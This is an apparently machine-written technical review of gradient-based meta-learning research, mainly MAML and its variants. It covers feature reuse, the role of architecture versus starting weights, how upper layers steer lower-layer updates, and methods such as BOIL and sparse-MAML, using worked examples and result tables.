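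They then measured how much information the features held about unseen classes by freezing each body and training one new head on all the test classes together. Ordinary training gave the most informative features in every comparison. MAML's features became less informative as the network got deeper. On miniImageNet, MAML's few-shot accuracy tended to be higher when its features were less informative (a correlation of −0.77), but this correlation comes from only 15 results across three network designs, and the correlation was strongly positive for one other pair of datasets.

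The difference follows from what each method optimises. Huisman and colleagues illustrate it with two artificial tasks that share a single weight x and have losses of 1.3(x − 5)² and (x − 100)². Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses, which gives x = 46. MAML, with one inner step at a learning rate of 0.2, minimises the sum of the losses after that step, which gives a starting point of x = 57. The first task has the steeper loss, so its gradient steps are larger and the starting point can be farther from its optimum. MAML can therefore learn features that are worse before adaptation if the inner loop can make up for them, which helps on tasks like those in training and may hurt on others.

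Two further experiments show that MAML's starting weights hold more than general features. Replacing the trained head with a random one before adaptation lowered accuracy, even with more inner steps. The trained head also produced larger gradients in the first few steps. Giving MAML more support images per class in training made it worse on 1-shot tests, so the starting weights seem tuned to learning from very little data.

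The objection therefore shows that few-shot image tests don't require meta-learning. It also strengthens the case for feature reuse, since a frozen body with a new head did as well as any other method. It doesn't settle whether a network can store a useful way of adapting, because that is largely unnecessary on these tests when the features are good enough.

### Architecture or starting weights

MAML puts inductive bias into a network's starting weights, but the architecture also supplies some, for example through a convolutional network's sliding filters. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether one source can replace the other. They meta-trained 430 networks, which included convolutional networks, transformers, LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and fully connected networks, using Meta-SGD, a variant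 of MAML that also learns a learning rate for every weight.

One test was to distinguish 20 Omniglot characters given five examples of each, where random guessing gives 5% accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%) after 200 training steps from random weights and after one step from meta-learned weights.

| Network | Random weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
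|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

Meta-learning brought the transformer from near chance to within about 5 points of the convolutional network, so the starting weights can supply much of the bias that the transformer's design lacks. The LSTM still performed poorly. The convolutional network was the least affected when the training alphabets were less varied. On a simpler problem, learning rules about the colour, shape, size and pattern of objects, meta-learning almost removed the performance differences between designs.

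The limits were clearest in modular arithmetic, where the network has to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy examples. Meta-training used divisors from 1 to 20, and testing used divisors from 21 to 40. For every design, the mean squared error was below 0.3 on the training divisors and above 50 on the new ones. Given 100 examples of a new function, every meta-trained network did worse than a randomly initialised one of the same kind after a single step. A plot of one LSTM shows its predictions skewed towards the remainder functions from meta-training.

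Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights, except on tasks far from the training tasks. This slightly overstates the role of the weights, because Meta-SGD's learning rates are also a source of inductive bias. A learning rate of zero would freeze a layer, so learning these rates can determine which parts of the network adapt.

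## How upper layers steer the updates of lower layers

Freezing tests show which layers the inner loop has to change, but not which layers determine how the others change. Upper layers can affect how lower layers change, because backpropagation multiplies the error by the upper layers' weights before it reaches the lower ones. Arnold and colleagues argue that MAML relies on this effect and therefore needs more layers than the tasks alone would require. In their explanation, meta-training prepares the upper layers to transform the lower layers' gradients so that the network can adapt to a task in a few steps.

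### One weight or two

They worked out the idea on a very small problem. Each task is to predict y from a single number x, where y is θx plus noise and the target θ varies across tasks with an average of zero. The shallow model predicts cx. The deep model predicts abx, where b is the lower weight, because it multiplies x first, and a is the upper weight. Both models can make the same predictions, since any c is the product of some a and b.

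With half the mean squared error as the loss and inputs of variance 1, the inner-loop steps are

c ← c − α(c − θ)

b ← b − αa(ab − θ)

a ← a − αb(ab − θ)

The best starting point for the shallow model is c = 0, because the targets are positive as often as negative. One step takes c to αθ. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a target θ of 2, c goes from 0 to 0.2, a tenth of the way to the target.

For the deep model, the MAML loss has a minimum at a = 1/√α and b = 0. With α = 0.1, a is 3.16. Before adaptation, this model predicts zero for every x, as the shallow model does. For a target of 2, the adaptation step adds 0.1 × 3.16 × 2 = 0.632 to b, so the product ab becomes 3.16 × 0.632 = 2.0. The upper weight a does not change, because its gradient is b(ab − θ) and b is 0 when the step begins. The step reaches any target θ exactly, because it always sets b to √α θ. Averaged over tasks whose targets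 have variance 1, the squared error left after one step (apart from noise) is 0.81 for the shallow model and 0 for the deep one.

Setting both a and b to 0 also gives a prediction of zero everywhere, but it is a bad initialization. Both gradients are zero there, so the inner loop can never change either one, and the point is a local maximum of the MAML loss.

The deep model's starting point is also steadier during meta-training. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, one training task with target 2 moves the shallow model's c from 0 to 0.016, and the next task moves it again. In the deep model, the outer gradient for b, with a held fixed, contains the factor (1 − αa²)², which is zero at the minimum, so no task moves b.

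### A learned step size

A shallow model with a learning rate of 1 also reaches every target in one step, so this derivation is a weaker argument for depth than it appears. When only b moves, the product ab changes by αa²(θ − ab). The upper weight a therefore only multiplies the learning rate α by a², which makes the effective rate 1.

Arnold and colleagues reply that with α = 1 the shallow model's MAML loss is constant, so meta-learning cannot take place. The loss is constant because one step takes the model to the target from any starting c, so the loss is already at its lowest possible value and there is nothing left to learn. In one dimension, the second weight stores a step size, and any method that tunes the inner learning rate could replace it.

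In this derivation, the steering weight can also be the lower one. The MAML loss has four equally good minima, and in two of them a is 0 and b is ±1/√α, so the lower weight stays still and sets the step size for the upper weight, as the body does for the head in ANIL. The theorem about ANIL by Collins and colleagues assumes a many-dimensional version of this condition, in which the body starts with αBᵀB equal to the identity matrix.

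### Turning the gradient

With several outputs, a second layer can do something that no learning rate can. Suppose a network computes ABx, so that it behaves like a single layer with weights W = AB. If the inner loop moves only B, the effective weights change by

ΔW = −α A Aᵀ G

where G is the gradient that a single layer with weights W would receive. Multiplying by AAᵀ can rescale the gradient and also turn it in a new direction.

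Suppose a network forecasts how far tomorrow's temperature will be from normal in two neighbouring towns, with each region as a separate task. The lower layer holds two weights, both 0, and the upper matrix A has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The support set contains one measurement, 2 degrees above normal in the first town. A single-layer model with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise its forecast for the first town by 0.2 and leave the second at 0, because the measurement gives no gradient for the second town. In the two-layer network, the error passes down through A and gives the lower weights gradients of −6 and −2. One step takes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and the forecasts become 3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0 for the first town and 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 for the second.

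A separate learning rate for every weight could not do this, since any rate multiplied by a zero gradient is still zero. The matrix A encodes the assumption that neighbouring towns tend to be warmer than normal together. This inductive bias affects how the model responds to evidence but not its forecasts before adaptation, which are zero for both towns whatever A contains. Arnold and colleagues point out that extra parameters transform the gradient's direction in this way, but they found the many-dimensional case hard to analyse and turned to experiments.

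Saunshi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning*, proved a many-dimensional result for one family of tasks. Inputs have d independent components, and the answer is the projection of the input on a fixed direction, plus noise. The direction is w\* for half the tasks and −w\* for the other half. With a single linear layer, no starting point is better than zero, and the number of examples a new task requires grows in proportion to d. This holds even after meta-training on infinitely many tasks, and neither early stopping nor a penalty on large weights helps.

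With a second linear layer and Reptile training, the number of examples needed for a new task no longer depends on d. Reptile, a relative of MAML, repeatedly trains on a task and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. Tasks of opposite sign cancel out in the head, but every task increases the lower layer's response along w\* and leaves its response in other directions unchanged. After enough tasks, the lower layer amplifies w\* so strongly that a new head, kept small by a penalty, fits the useful direction and mostly ignores the rest.

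In this proof, too, the lower layer steers and the head adapts, so it is better evidence that a second layer is needed than that upper layers steer the updates of lower ones. It also covers only two linear layers, one shared direction and training tasks with unlimited data. Saunshi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the lower layer is the identity matrix and each task has its own perfect head. This network solves every training task but learns a new one no faster than a single layer does, so performance on the training tasks does not show whether a network has learned how to learn.

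Single-layer models can sometimes benefit from meta-learning. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Why Does MAML Outperform ERM?*, studied linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where a hard task needs more gradient steps. They found that MAML can substantially outperform ordinary training on all the tasks together, but only if the tasks differ in hardness. The tasks in the proof by Saunshi and colleagues, like the one-dimensional targets, are all equally hard.

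### Adding layers that add no capacity

A chain of linear layers with no non-linear function between them computes the same kind of function as one linear layer, because the product of several matrices is a matrix. Arnold and colleagues used this to add depth without expanding the set of functions the model can compute. They meta-trained a linear classifier on Omniglot, CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet (at 32 by 32 pixels). After adaptation it did barely better than guessing, although the same classifier did far better when trained on plenty of data from each test task. Adding linear layers brought the meta-learned model much closer to that better result.

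They tuned the learning rates separately for each model, so a badly chosen step size is not an obvious explanation. But the failure is more extreme than the theory predicts. In one of their tests, each task was to separate points in a plane with a straight line through the origin. After one step, the linear model was again at chance, while models with two or three extra linear layers were nearly perfect. A linear classifier that starts from zero should do well here. Its first step moves the weights along the average of (y − ½)x, where the labels y are 0 and 1, and with enough examples this points in the right direction. The step size does not matter, because only the direction of the weights decides the class. The result therefore probably reflects where meta-training left the weights, or some detail of the set-up, more than a limit of linear models. Drift in the shallow model's starting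 point could be part of the cause.

A more convincing experiment took the successful deep linear models and multiplied their linear layers into one before adapting them to new tasks. The collapsed model made the same predictions but adapted poorly. In the one-dimensional case, collapsing a = 3.16 and b = 0 gives c = 0, and the first step reaches 0.2 instead of 2. The experiment also counts against the suggestion that extra layers help only because surplus weights let gradient descent find a better function, since collapsing the layers left the function unchanged.

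Extra linear layers helped small convolutional networks as well. On tasks with five classes and five examples of each, they raised the accuracy of a two-layer network from about 67% to 88.1% on Omniglot and from 52.6% to 60.5% on miniImageNet. With four convolutional layers, they raised accuracy from 70.9% to 74.4% on CIFAR-FS but lowered it slightly on Omniglot, from 98.5% to 98.1%. With six, they made almost no difference on any of the three datasets.

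### A separate network for the gradient

If upper layers help by transforming gradients, a separate network that does only that should help too. Arnold and colleagues built such a network, Meta-KFO, which takes the gradient of a weight matrix and returns the update to apply. A gradient G with n rows and m columns has nm entries, so a full linear transformation of it would need a matrix with (nm)² numbers. Meta-KFO instead computes L G R, where L and R are learned matrices with n² and m² numbers. It applies this several times, with a non-linear function in between. The outer loop trains Meta-KFO together with the starting weights. The network that makes predictions on the query set is no larger than before.

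The table shows accuracy (%) for a network with two convolutional layers. Meta-SGD learns a separate learning rate for each weight. Meta-Curvature and T-Nets, explained below, transform gradients with learned matrices. T-Nets cannot work with ANIL.

| Addition | Omniglot, MAML | Omniglot, ANIL | CIFAR-FS, MAML | CIFAR-FS, ANIL | miniImageNet, MAML | miniImageNet, ANIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
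| None | 66.6 | 91.0 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Linear layers | 88.1 | 93.0 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 60.5 | 56.6 |
| Meta-SGD | 74.1 | 92.5 | 62.8 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 57.5 |
| Meta-Curvature | 94.6 | 92.7 | 68.4 | 67.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| T-Nets | 92.3 | – | 66.4 | – | 58.5 | – |
| Meta-KFO | 96.6 | 94.4 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 62.7 |

The comparison with Meta-SGD tests whether the benefit comes only from better step sizes. On Omniglot and CIFAR-FS, adding separate learning rates to MAML gave only a small part of the gain from methods that can also change the gradient's direction. On miniImageNet, separate learning rates did as well as any of those methods. So the direction seems to matter on the first two datasets, and step sizes may be enough on miniImageNet.

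The ANIL columns weaken the claim about depth. On Omniglot, keeping the body fixed in the inner loop raised accuracy from 66.6% to 91.0%, about four-fifths of the gain from adding Meta-KFO to MAML. A two-layer network can therefore meta-learn these tasks fairly well without anything added. Much of MAML's trouble came from bad updates to the lower layers, which an engineer can avoid by steering those updates or skipping them.

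Arnold and colleagues say the best evidence for their account is that Meta-KFO helps less as the network gets deeper, because the upper layers of a deep network already do what Meta-KFO does. They call such layers "external meta-optimizers that work from the inside". The table shows accuracy (%) on tasks with ten classes, taken from the 2019 version of the paper, which has the clearest figures.

| Convolutional layers | Omniglot, MAML | Omniglot, with Meta-KFO | CIFAR-FS, MAML | CIFAR-FS, with Meta-KFO |
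|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 66.5 | 24.9 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 60.9 | 91.1 | 38.4 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 |

The gain has to shrink on Omniglot, because a network at 97.6% has little room to improve. CIFAR-FS is a fairer test, and the gain also fell there, from 17 points to 1. But in later experiments with five classes per task, Meta-KFO added 7.4 points with two layers, 3.9 with three, 2.9 with four and 4.5 with six. If upper layers took over transforming gradients, the gain should have kept falling.

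Meta-KFO also adds many weights. In the 2019 experiments on miniImageNet, the two-layer network had about 18,000 weights and Meta-KFO had about 2.6 million. The adapted network has no extra capacity, but the whole system has far more room to store what the training tasks have in common, so some of the gain might come from its size.

### Preconditioning

All of these methods change the inner-loop step to

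θ ← θ − α P ∇L(θ)

where the matrix P transforms the gradient before the update, which is called preconditioning. In MAML, P is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In Meta-SGD it is diagonal, so it can stretch or shrink each component but cannot mix them.

Preconditioning is older than meta-learning. Newton's method, for example, uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives to take longer steps in directions where the loss is flat. Park and Oliva (2019), in *Meta-Curvature*, argue that such methods may quickly overfit when examples are few, because they calculate P from the training loss alone. Their method learns P in the outer loop, where the query set shows whether an update generalised.

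A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 36,864 weights, so a full P would have 1.36 billion entries. Meta-Curvature replaces it with three small matrices that mix the gradient across output channels, across input channels and across positions in the filter. Together they have 64² + 64² + 9² = 8,273 entries. All three start as identity matrices, so training begins as ordinary MAML.

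Park and Oliva also worked out what one outer step teaches P. Let gᵢ be the support-set gradient of training task i, and qᵢ the query-set gradient after that task's inner step. If g is the support-set gradient of a new task, the transformed gradient becomes

P g + αβ Σᵢ (gᵢ · g) qᵢ

When the new task's gradient resembles the one from task i, the product gᵢ · g is large, and the update shifts towards the direction that would have helped task i on its query set. In the forecasting example, P would learn to raise both forecasts together from training regions where the support set had only the first town's temperature and the query set had both. *Meta-Curvature* derives this formula for fixed starting weights, but in practice the outer loop changes the weights and P at the same time. In few-shot audio classification, *Episodic fine-tuning prototypical networks for optimization-based few-shot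 learning* (2024) credits Meta-Curvature with smoother training, better generalisation and faster adaptation than MAML.

T-Nets are the method closest to the two-weight model because they put the transformation inside the network. *Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Learned Layerwise Metric and Subspace* (2018) describes layers that compute TWx, where the inner loop changes W and only the outer loop changes T. By the same algebra as in the forecasting example, an update to W changes the product TW by −αTTᵀG, so P is TTᵀ. Because T and W are both linear, multiplying them together after adaptation gives a network of the original size.

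*Meta-Learning with Warped Gradient Descent* (Flennerhag, Rusu and colleagues, 2019) introduced WarpGrad, which replaces T with whole non-linear layers. These "warp-layers" sit between the layers that adapt and stay fixed in the inner loop. Since a non-linear layer passes the error back differently for different inputs, the way it transforms the gradient depends on the data as well as on the weights. WarpGrad trains the warp-layers by checking at many points in the inner loop whether the next step helped, without backpropagating through the whole loop. This allows far longer adaptation than MAML does.

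On miniImageNet, adding linear warp-layers to MAML raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.3% with one example per class and from 63.2% to 68.4% with five. In a harder test, each task had ten classes from another ImageNet subset, with 640 images per class and 640 inner steps. WarpGrad reached 80.4%, compared with 76.5% for Reptile and 58.1% for training from random weights. On Omniglot, non-linear warp-layers had a final error of about 11%, compared with about 15% for linear ones.

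Learned steering can also limit forgetting. In another experiment, Flennerhag and colleagues trained a network on five parts of a curve, one after another, and trained the warp-layers to keep the loss low on both the current part and earlier ones. When training moved to a new part, the error on the old parts immediately rose from around 0.001 to 0.01, but then stayed there.

WarpGrad isolates steering less cleanly than Meta-KFO does, because its warp-layers also process the activations in the forward pass and make the network larger. However, WarpGrad did about as well when the layers that adapt started from random weights as when they started from meta-learned ones. With random starting weights, everything the network had learned from earlier tasks was in layers that the inner loop never changed.

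### Essential layers that never move

The steering results suggest that part of a network's bias concerns how to learn, and that a layer can hold this bias without changing during adaptation. The layer-specialisation hypothesis does not account for such a layer, because it assumes that every layer either holds general features or adapts to the task.

A freezing test cannot detect a layer that steers the others but does not itself change. In the two-weight model, freezing the weight a makes no difference to adaptation, because a does not move anyway. Adaptation still depends on a, however. If a is replaced with 1, the starting predictions are still zero for every x, but one step reaches 0.2 instead of 2. To find out whether a layer steers the others, one has to change it and then see how well the rest of the network learns.

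Arnold and colleagues tested a noisy head, and Huisman and colleagues tested a random one. Both changes lowered accuracy, but they also made the head's own predictions worse, so the experiments don't cleanly separate steering from prediction. Arnold and colleagues also report that adaptation still worked as long as the head's scale did not change much. This suggests that the head mainly controls the size of the steps in the layers below, as in one dimension, and not their direction.

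How upper layers steer lower layers matters only if the lower layers change in the inner loop. In the miniImageNet experiments by Raghu and colleagues, the body barely changed there, so upper layers could have contributed little by transforming its gradients. They probably contribute more in networks like those of Arnold and colleagues, where the inner learning rate was much higher and the last convolutional layer had to adapt.

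These experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Most used convolutional networks with at most six layers, on few-shot image tasks, with an outer loop that rewarded fast adaptation. The upper layers of a large pretrained model transform the gradients that reach the layers below in the same way, but ordinary pretraining rewards good predictions and doesn't directly reward useful gradients.

LoRA has the structure of the two-weight model. Its matrix B starts at zero and its matrix A does not, so the first step changes only B, and A determines which directions of the layer's input the update can respond to. Engineers normally fill A with random numbers. Experiments on small convolutional networks cannot show whether an A learned from many tasks would make a large model adapt faster. A researcher could also test for steering in a pretrained model by taking two neighbouring weight matrices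 with no non-linear function between them and multiplying the upper one by an invertible matrix and the lower one by its inverse. Their product would stay the same, and so would the model's outputs, but the lower matrix would receive a different gradient. If the researcher then trained only the lower matrix on a new task, in both the original and the changed model, any difference in how well they learned would come from how the upper matrix steered the updates.

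## Choosing where the inner loop acts

MAML, ANIL and the methods that precondition gradients all adapt a network with a few gradient steps. They differ in which weights take those steps and how large the steps are. Giving the body and the head separate inner learning rates puts most of them on one scale:

θ_body′ = θ_body − α_body ∇L(θ; support)

θ_head′ = θ_head − α_head ∇L(θ; support)

MAML uses the same inner-loop learning rate for the body and the head, and ANIL sets the body's rate to zero. *BOIL* (Body Only update in Inner Loop; Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) sets the head's rate to zero instead. Meta-SGD learns a separate rate for every weight. In all of these methods, the outer loop still trains every layer.

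### Why a frozen head forces the features to move

Suppose a network has two units before the head, and the head's weights are (1, 0) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second. In the current task, the first output stands for dog and the second for frog. Before adaptation, the body produces the features (1, 1) for both a photograph of a dog and one of a frog, so the network assigns each class a probability of one half.

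ANIL cannot learn the task from this starting point, because the head receives the same features for the dog and the frog and their gradients cancel. If the head is frozen instead, the gradient of the dog's loss with respect to its features is (−0.5, 0.5). A gradient step of size 1 on the features would move the dog to (1.5, 0.5) and the frog to (0.5, 1.5), and the unchanged head would then classify both correctly. If the next task swapped the two outputs, the features would move in the opposite directions from the same starting point.

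In practice the inner loop changes the body's weights rather than the features directly. The features of the two photographs can therefore move apart only if the layer that changes already receives different inputs. BOIL's lower layers supply those differences. Oh and colleagues classified miniImageNet photographs by the cosine similarity of their features, without the head, in 5-way 5-shot tasks. Before adaptation, BOIL's features after the third convolutional layer gave 49.4% accuracy, close to MAML's 51.0%. After the fourth layer they gave only 32.0%, compared with 64.6% for MAML. One inner step raised BOIL's fourth-layer accuracy to 64.6%.

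CKA shows the same concentration, with BOIL's activations changing substantially only in the fourth layer, the top of the body, although the lower layers' gradients were somewhat larger than under MAML. BOIL therefore changes representations, but mostly where the layer-specialisation hypothesis predicts. The fourth layer plays a different role from a head, because it applies a non-linear transformation to features that do not yet separate the classes well.

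The head seems to need very little content. In a further test on Cars, a set of photographs labelled by type of car, Oh and colleagues gave the head random weights with perpendicular rows of equal length and never trained it. BOIL reached almost the same accuracy after enough training. The frozen head mainly has to give each class its own direction. It also acts as a preconditioner for the layers below, since every gradient they receive passes through it.

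### How much of BOIL's lead comes from the settings

The main experiments used one inner step with a learning rate of 0.5. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that these settings suit BOIL better than the other methods. They also tested all three methods with MAML's original settings, which use a learning rate of 0.01, up to ten steps and a narrower network. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy (%) for a network with four convolutional layers.

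| Meta-trained on | Tested on | MAML, rate 0.5 | ANIL, rate 0.5 | BOIL, rate 0.5 | MAML, rate 0.01 | ANIL, rate 0.01 | BOIL, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 61.75 | 63.04 | 66.45 | 64.83 | 62.59 | 64.40 |
| Cars | Cars | 53.23 | 61.95 | 75.18 | 69.27 | 62.67 | 68.56 |
| miniImageNet | Cars | 44.56 | 46.55 | 50.64 | 48.25 | 45.44 | 48.39 |
| Cars | miniImageNet | 30.64 | 35.38 | 44.51 | 43.52 | 36.89 | 43.34 |
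| Cars | CUB (birds) | 32.18 | 37.99 | 45.91 | 45.12 | 40.38 | 46.32 |

On Cars, BOIL leads MAML by 22 points at the higher rate, but MAML recovers 16 of them with its own settings. With each method at its better setting, BOIL leads by about 6 points on Cars, 2.4 on the transfer from miniImageNet to Cars, and 1 to 2 on the rest. These gains are real but modest, and two settings are not a full search for either method. BOIL's lead held up better with one example per class, where it beat MAML on every test even when both used MAML's settings (50.5% against 46.0% on Cars).

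BOIL also adapts in fewer steps. At the lower rate on miniImageNet, it reached 58.2% accuracy after one step, while MAML stayed at chance for two steps and reached 60.3% on the third.

Oh and colleagues conclude that representation change is necessary for meta-learning, especially across domains, but their own test without the head weakens this claim for miniImageNet. There, ANIL's fixed features, compared by cosine similarity, scored 66.1%, nearly matching BOIL's 66.5% with its head. On Cars, ANIL scored 67.0% and BOIL 75.2%. Changing the features therefore seems to help distinguish similar cars but to make hardly any difference for miniImageNet's more varied classes.

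Letting the head move even slightly did a lot of damage. The body's learning rate stayed at 0.5 in this experiment.

| Head's inner learning rate | miniImageNet, 5-shot (%) | Cars, 5-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (BOIL) | 66.45 | 75.18 |
| 0.05 | 38.81 | 68.67 |
| 0.10 | 49.49 | 68.86 |
| 0.50 (MAML) | 61.75 | 53.23 |

Oh and colleagues say that accuracy falls as the head's learning rate grows. That roughly fits Cars, but on miniImageNet accuracy was lowest at the smallest non-zero rate and recovered at higher rates. A head that changes slightly may move too much to give the features a fixed target, but too little to learn the new assignment of classes by itself. No experiment tested this explanation, so the cause of the collapse is still unclear.

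BOIL also worked on a 12-layer ResNet. A ResNet's skip connections carry gradients directly to the lower blocks, so BOIL changed all the blocks quickly. Removing the last skip connection confined most of the change to the top block and raised accuracy on Cars from 81.0% to 84.0%. MAML reached 75.5% with the connection in place. On smaller images, removing the connection sometimes lowered accuracy, for example from 77.2% to 71.0% for a network meta-trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on FC100, another few-shot dataset made from CIFAR-100.

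### Updating one layer at a time

Freezing the head does not settle which part of the body the inner loop should update. Oh and colleagues therefore restricted the inner loop to one layer at a time. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy (%). Images are 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-FS and VGG-Flower, a set of flower photographs, and 84 by 84 in the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Layer 1 only | Layer 2 only | Layer 3 only | Layer 4 only | Head only (ANIL) | Layers 1–4 (BOIL) | Everything (MAML) |
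|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 54.7 | 41.1 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| Cars | 52.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 75.2 | 53.2 |
| CUB | 66.2 | 72.4 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-FS | 71.6 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| VGG-Flower | 78.0 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 79.8 | 75.1 |

On the larger images, the third convolutional layer was the best single layer to adapt in the inner loop, and on CUB it beat BOIL by more than 4 points. The first layer did badly on the larger images, which Oh and colleagues attribute to lower layers holding general features, but on the smaller images it did as well as any other. The advantage of adapting upper layers therefore depends on the dataset, even when the network and the kind of task stay the same.

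How well updating a single layer works also depends on the training. Khabarlak (2022), in *Faster Optimization-Based Meta-Learning Adaptation Phase*, tried single layers on CIFAR-FS, with a similar network and MAML's learning rate of 0.01. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, updating only the third or fourth convolutional layer raised accuracy above chance, but updating only the first did not. Oh and colleagues reached 71.6% on the same dataset by updating only the first layer. The difference is most likely due to the inner learning rate, which was probably fifty times higher in their experiments, and to how the network was prepared. Khabarlak seems to have restricted updates to single layers only after ordinary MAML training, so the first layer had never had to adapt alone.

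Khabarlak found that adapting the lower layers helped when tasks had two classes instead of five. Freezing the first layer and adapting the rest for ten steps lowered accuracy by 3 points in 2-way 5-shot tasks (from 87.6% to 84.6%), but by only 0.2 points in 5-way ones. Khabarlak suggests that two classes are more likely than five to belong to the same broad group, such as aquatic mammals, so adjusting the first layer to the group's colours helps. A random pair from CIFAR-100's 100 classes has about a 4% chance of sharing a group, so this explanation can apply to few of the tasks.

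Freezing the second layer and taking three steps instead of ten made adaptation three times as fast but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

### Learning which weights to freeze

Testing every combination of layers is feasible for a five-layer network, which has 31, but not for a deep one. von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning where to learn*, made the choice part of meta-training. Their method, sparse-MAML, gives every weight a score m and updates the weight in the inner loop only if its score is at least zero:

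φ ← φ − α (1[m ≥ 0] ∘ ∇L_support(φ))

Here ∘ multiplies weight by weight, and 1[m ≥ 0] is 1 for an active weight and 0 for a frozen one. The outer loop adjusts the scores by

m ← m + α γ (∇L_query ∘ Σ ∇L_support)

averaged over tasks, where γ is the learning rate for the scores and the sum runs over the inner steps. Suppose the support gradients for one weight add up to 3, so the inner loop lowers it. If the query gradient after adaptation is −1, the query set would now favour raising the weight, so the inner loop has moved it in a harmful direction or too far. The product is −3 and the score falls. A weight for which this keeps happening ends up frozen, and it can become active again if the two gradients later agree.

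About half the weights were frozen when meta-training began. On miniImageNet, the share rose to 75% for 5-shot tasks and 79% for 1-shot tasks. It was highest in the lowest layers and fell steadily towards the output. The method doesn't favour any depth, so this is good evidence that lower layers gain little from changing in the inner loop on this benchmark. The table gives 5-shot accuracy (%) after meta-training on miniImageNet, with the figures for the other methods taken from earlier papers.

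| Method | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 63.2 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 44.6 |
| ANIL | 61.5 | 66.5 | 55.8 | 46.6 |
| BOIL | 66.5 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 50.6 |
| Sparse-MAML | 67.0 | 68.8 | 60.6 | 52.6 |
| Sparse-MAML, improved mask training | 68.1 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 53.2 |

von Oswald and colleagues conclude that learning the pattern consistently beats choosing it by hand. That is slightly too strong, because BOIL beat the basic version on two of the three cross-domain tests and beat both versions on 1-shot CUB. The cross-domain figures for MAML also come from the experiments with settings that suit BOIL, and with its own settings MAML reached 48.3% on Cars.

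Sparse-MAML, which learns a mask that freezes some weights in the inner loop, became more accurate with more inner steps and a higher inner learning rate, while MAML improved much less. Sparse-MAML also froze a larger share of its weights in these settings. Freezing most weights probably lets the rest change more without overfitting.

The on-off mask also did about as well as learned rates. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, Meta-SGD reached 64.0% accuracy, and a version of sparse-MAML that learns non-negative rates reached 64.8% with 71% of its rates at zero. In a 12-layer ResNet, however, learned rates did better, reaching 73.0% against 70.0% for the mask. How far each weight moves may therefore matter more in larger networks.

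In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, the pattern reversed. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task, the weights nearest the output froze most. The ten digits stay the same across these tasks while the pixels change, so the upper layers can keep what they have learned if the lower layers adjust to each rotation. The learned masks kept slightly more accuracy on old tasks than learned rates did, 77.8% against 77.4% for rotations and 76.9% against 74.3% for shuffled pixels. In larger networks the freezing disappeared, presumably because the tasks no longer interfered with each other.

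The clearest case against adapting only the head comes from a stream of images that switched unpredictably between Omniglot characters, digits and pictures of clothes. With a 2% chance of a switch at each step, ANIL, which adapts only the head, classified 75.3% of the examples correctly, while MAML, which adapts every layer, classified 84.5% correctly. A method that keeps updating its starting weights during the stream reached 92.8%, and adding learned masks raised that to 94.2%.

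### Limiting how far a layer can move

A learning rate sets how fast a weight changes. Chen, Friesen and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage*, instead learn how far each layer may end up from its starting weights. Adaptation minimises

support loss + Σ ‖θ_m − φ_m‖² / (2σ_m²)

where φ_m holds layer m's starting weights, θ_m its adapted weights, and σ_m² is a learned variance. A large σ_m² leaves the layer free to move, and a value near zero ties it to its start.

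Suppose one weight starts at 0 and the support loss is ½(θ − 4)². With the shrinkage penalty and σ² = 1/3, the minimum is at θ = 1 however long adaptation lasts. Without the penalty, a learning rate of 0.01 takes the weight only to 0.38 after ten steps, but to 4 after 1,000. A low learning rate therefore only delays overfitting. On an artificial problem, Meta-SGD and the shrinkage method reached the same lowest error. Meta-SGD reached it at step 95, the number of steps it had trained with, and then began to overfit, while the shrinkage method did not. The comparison somewhat favours the shrinkage method because the data followed its assumptions.

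The variances have to be evaluated on query data. Chen and colleagues proved that fitting the weights and variances together on the same data pushes every variance to zero, so no layer adapts. This happens because a bell curve centred on the adapted weights becomes infinitely tall as it narrows.

The layer with the largest learned variance differed from one problem to the next:

- On Omniglot tasks with 20 characters from one alphabet, heavily distorted images and 100 inner steps, it was the output layer.
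- On standard few-shot Omniglot and miniImageNet, it was usually the last convolutional layer, just below the head. This matches the fourth-layer result of Arnold and colleagues.
- On fitting sine curves of varying height and phase, it was the first layer. A change of phase shifts the input, which first-layer weights can correct directly. Adapting that layer alone gave a low error and adapting any other layer alone did not.

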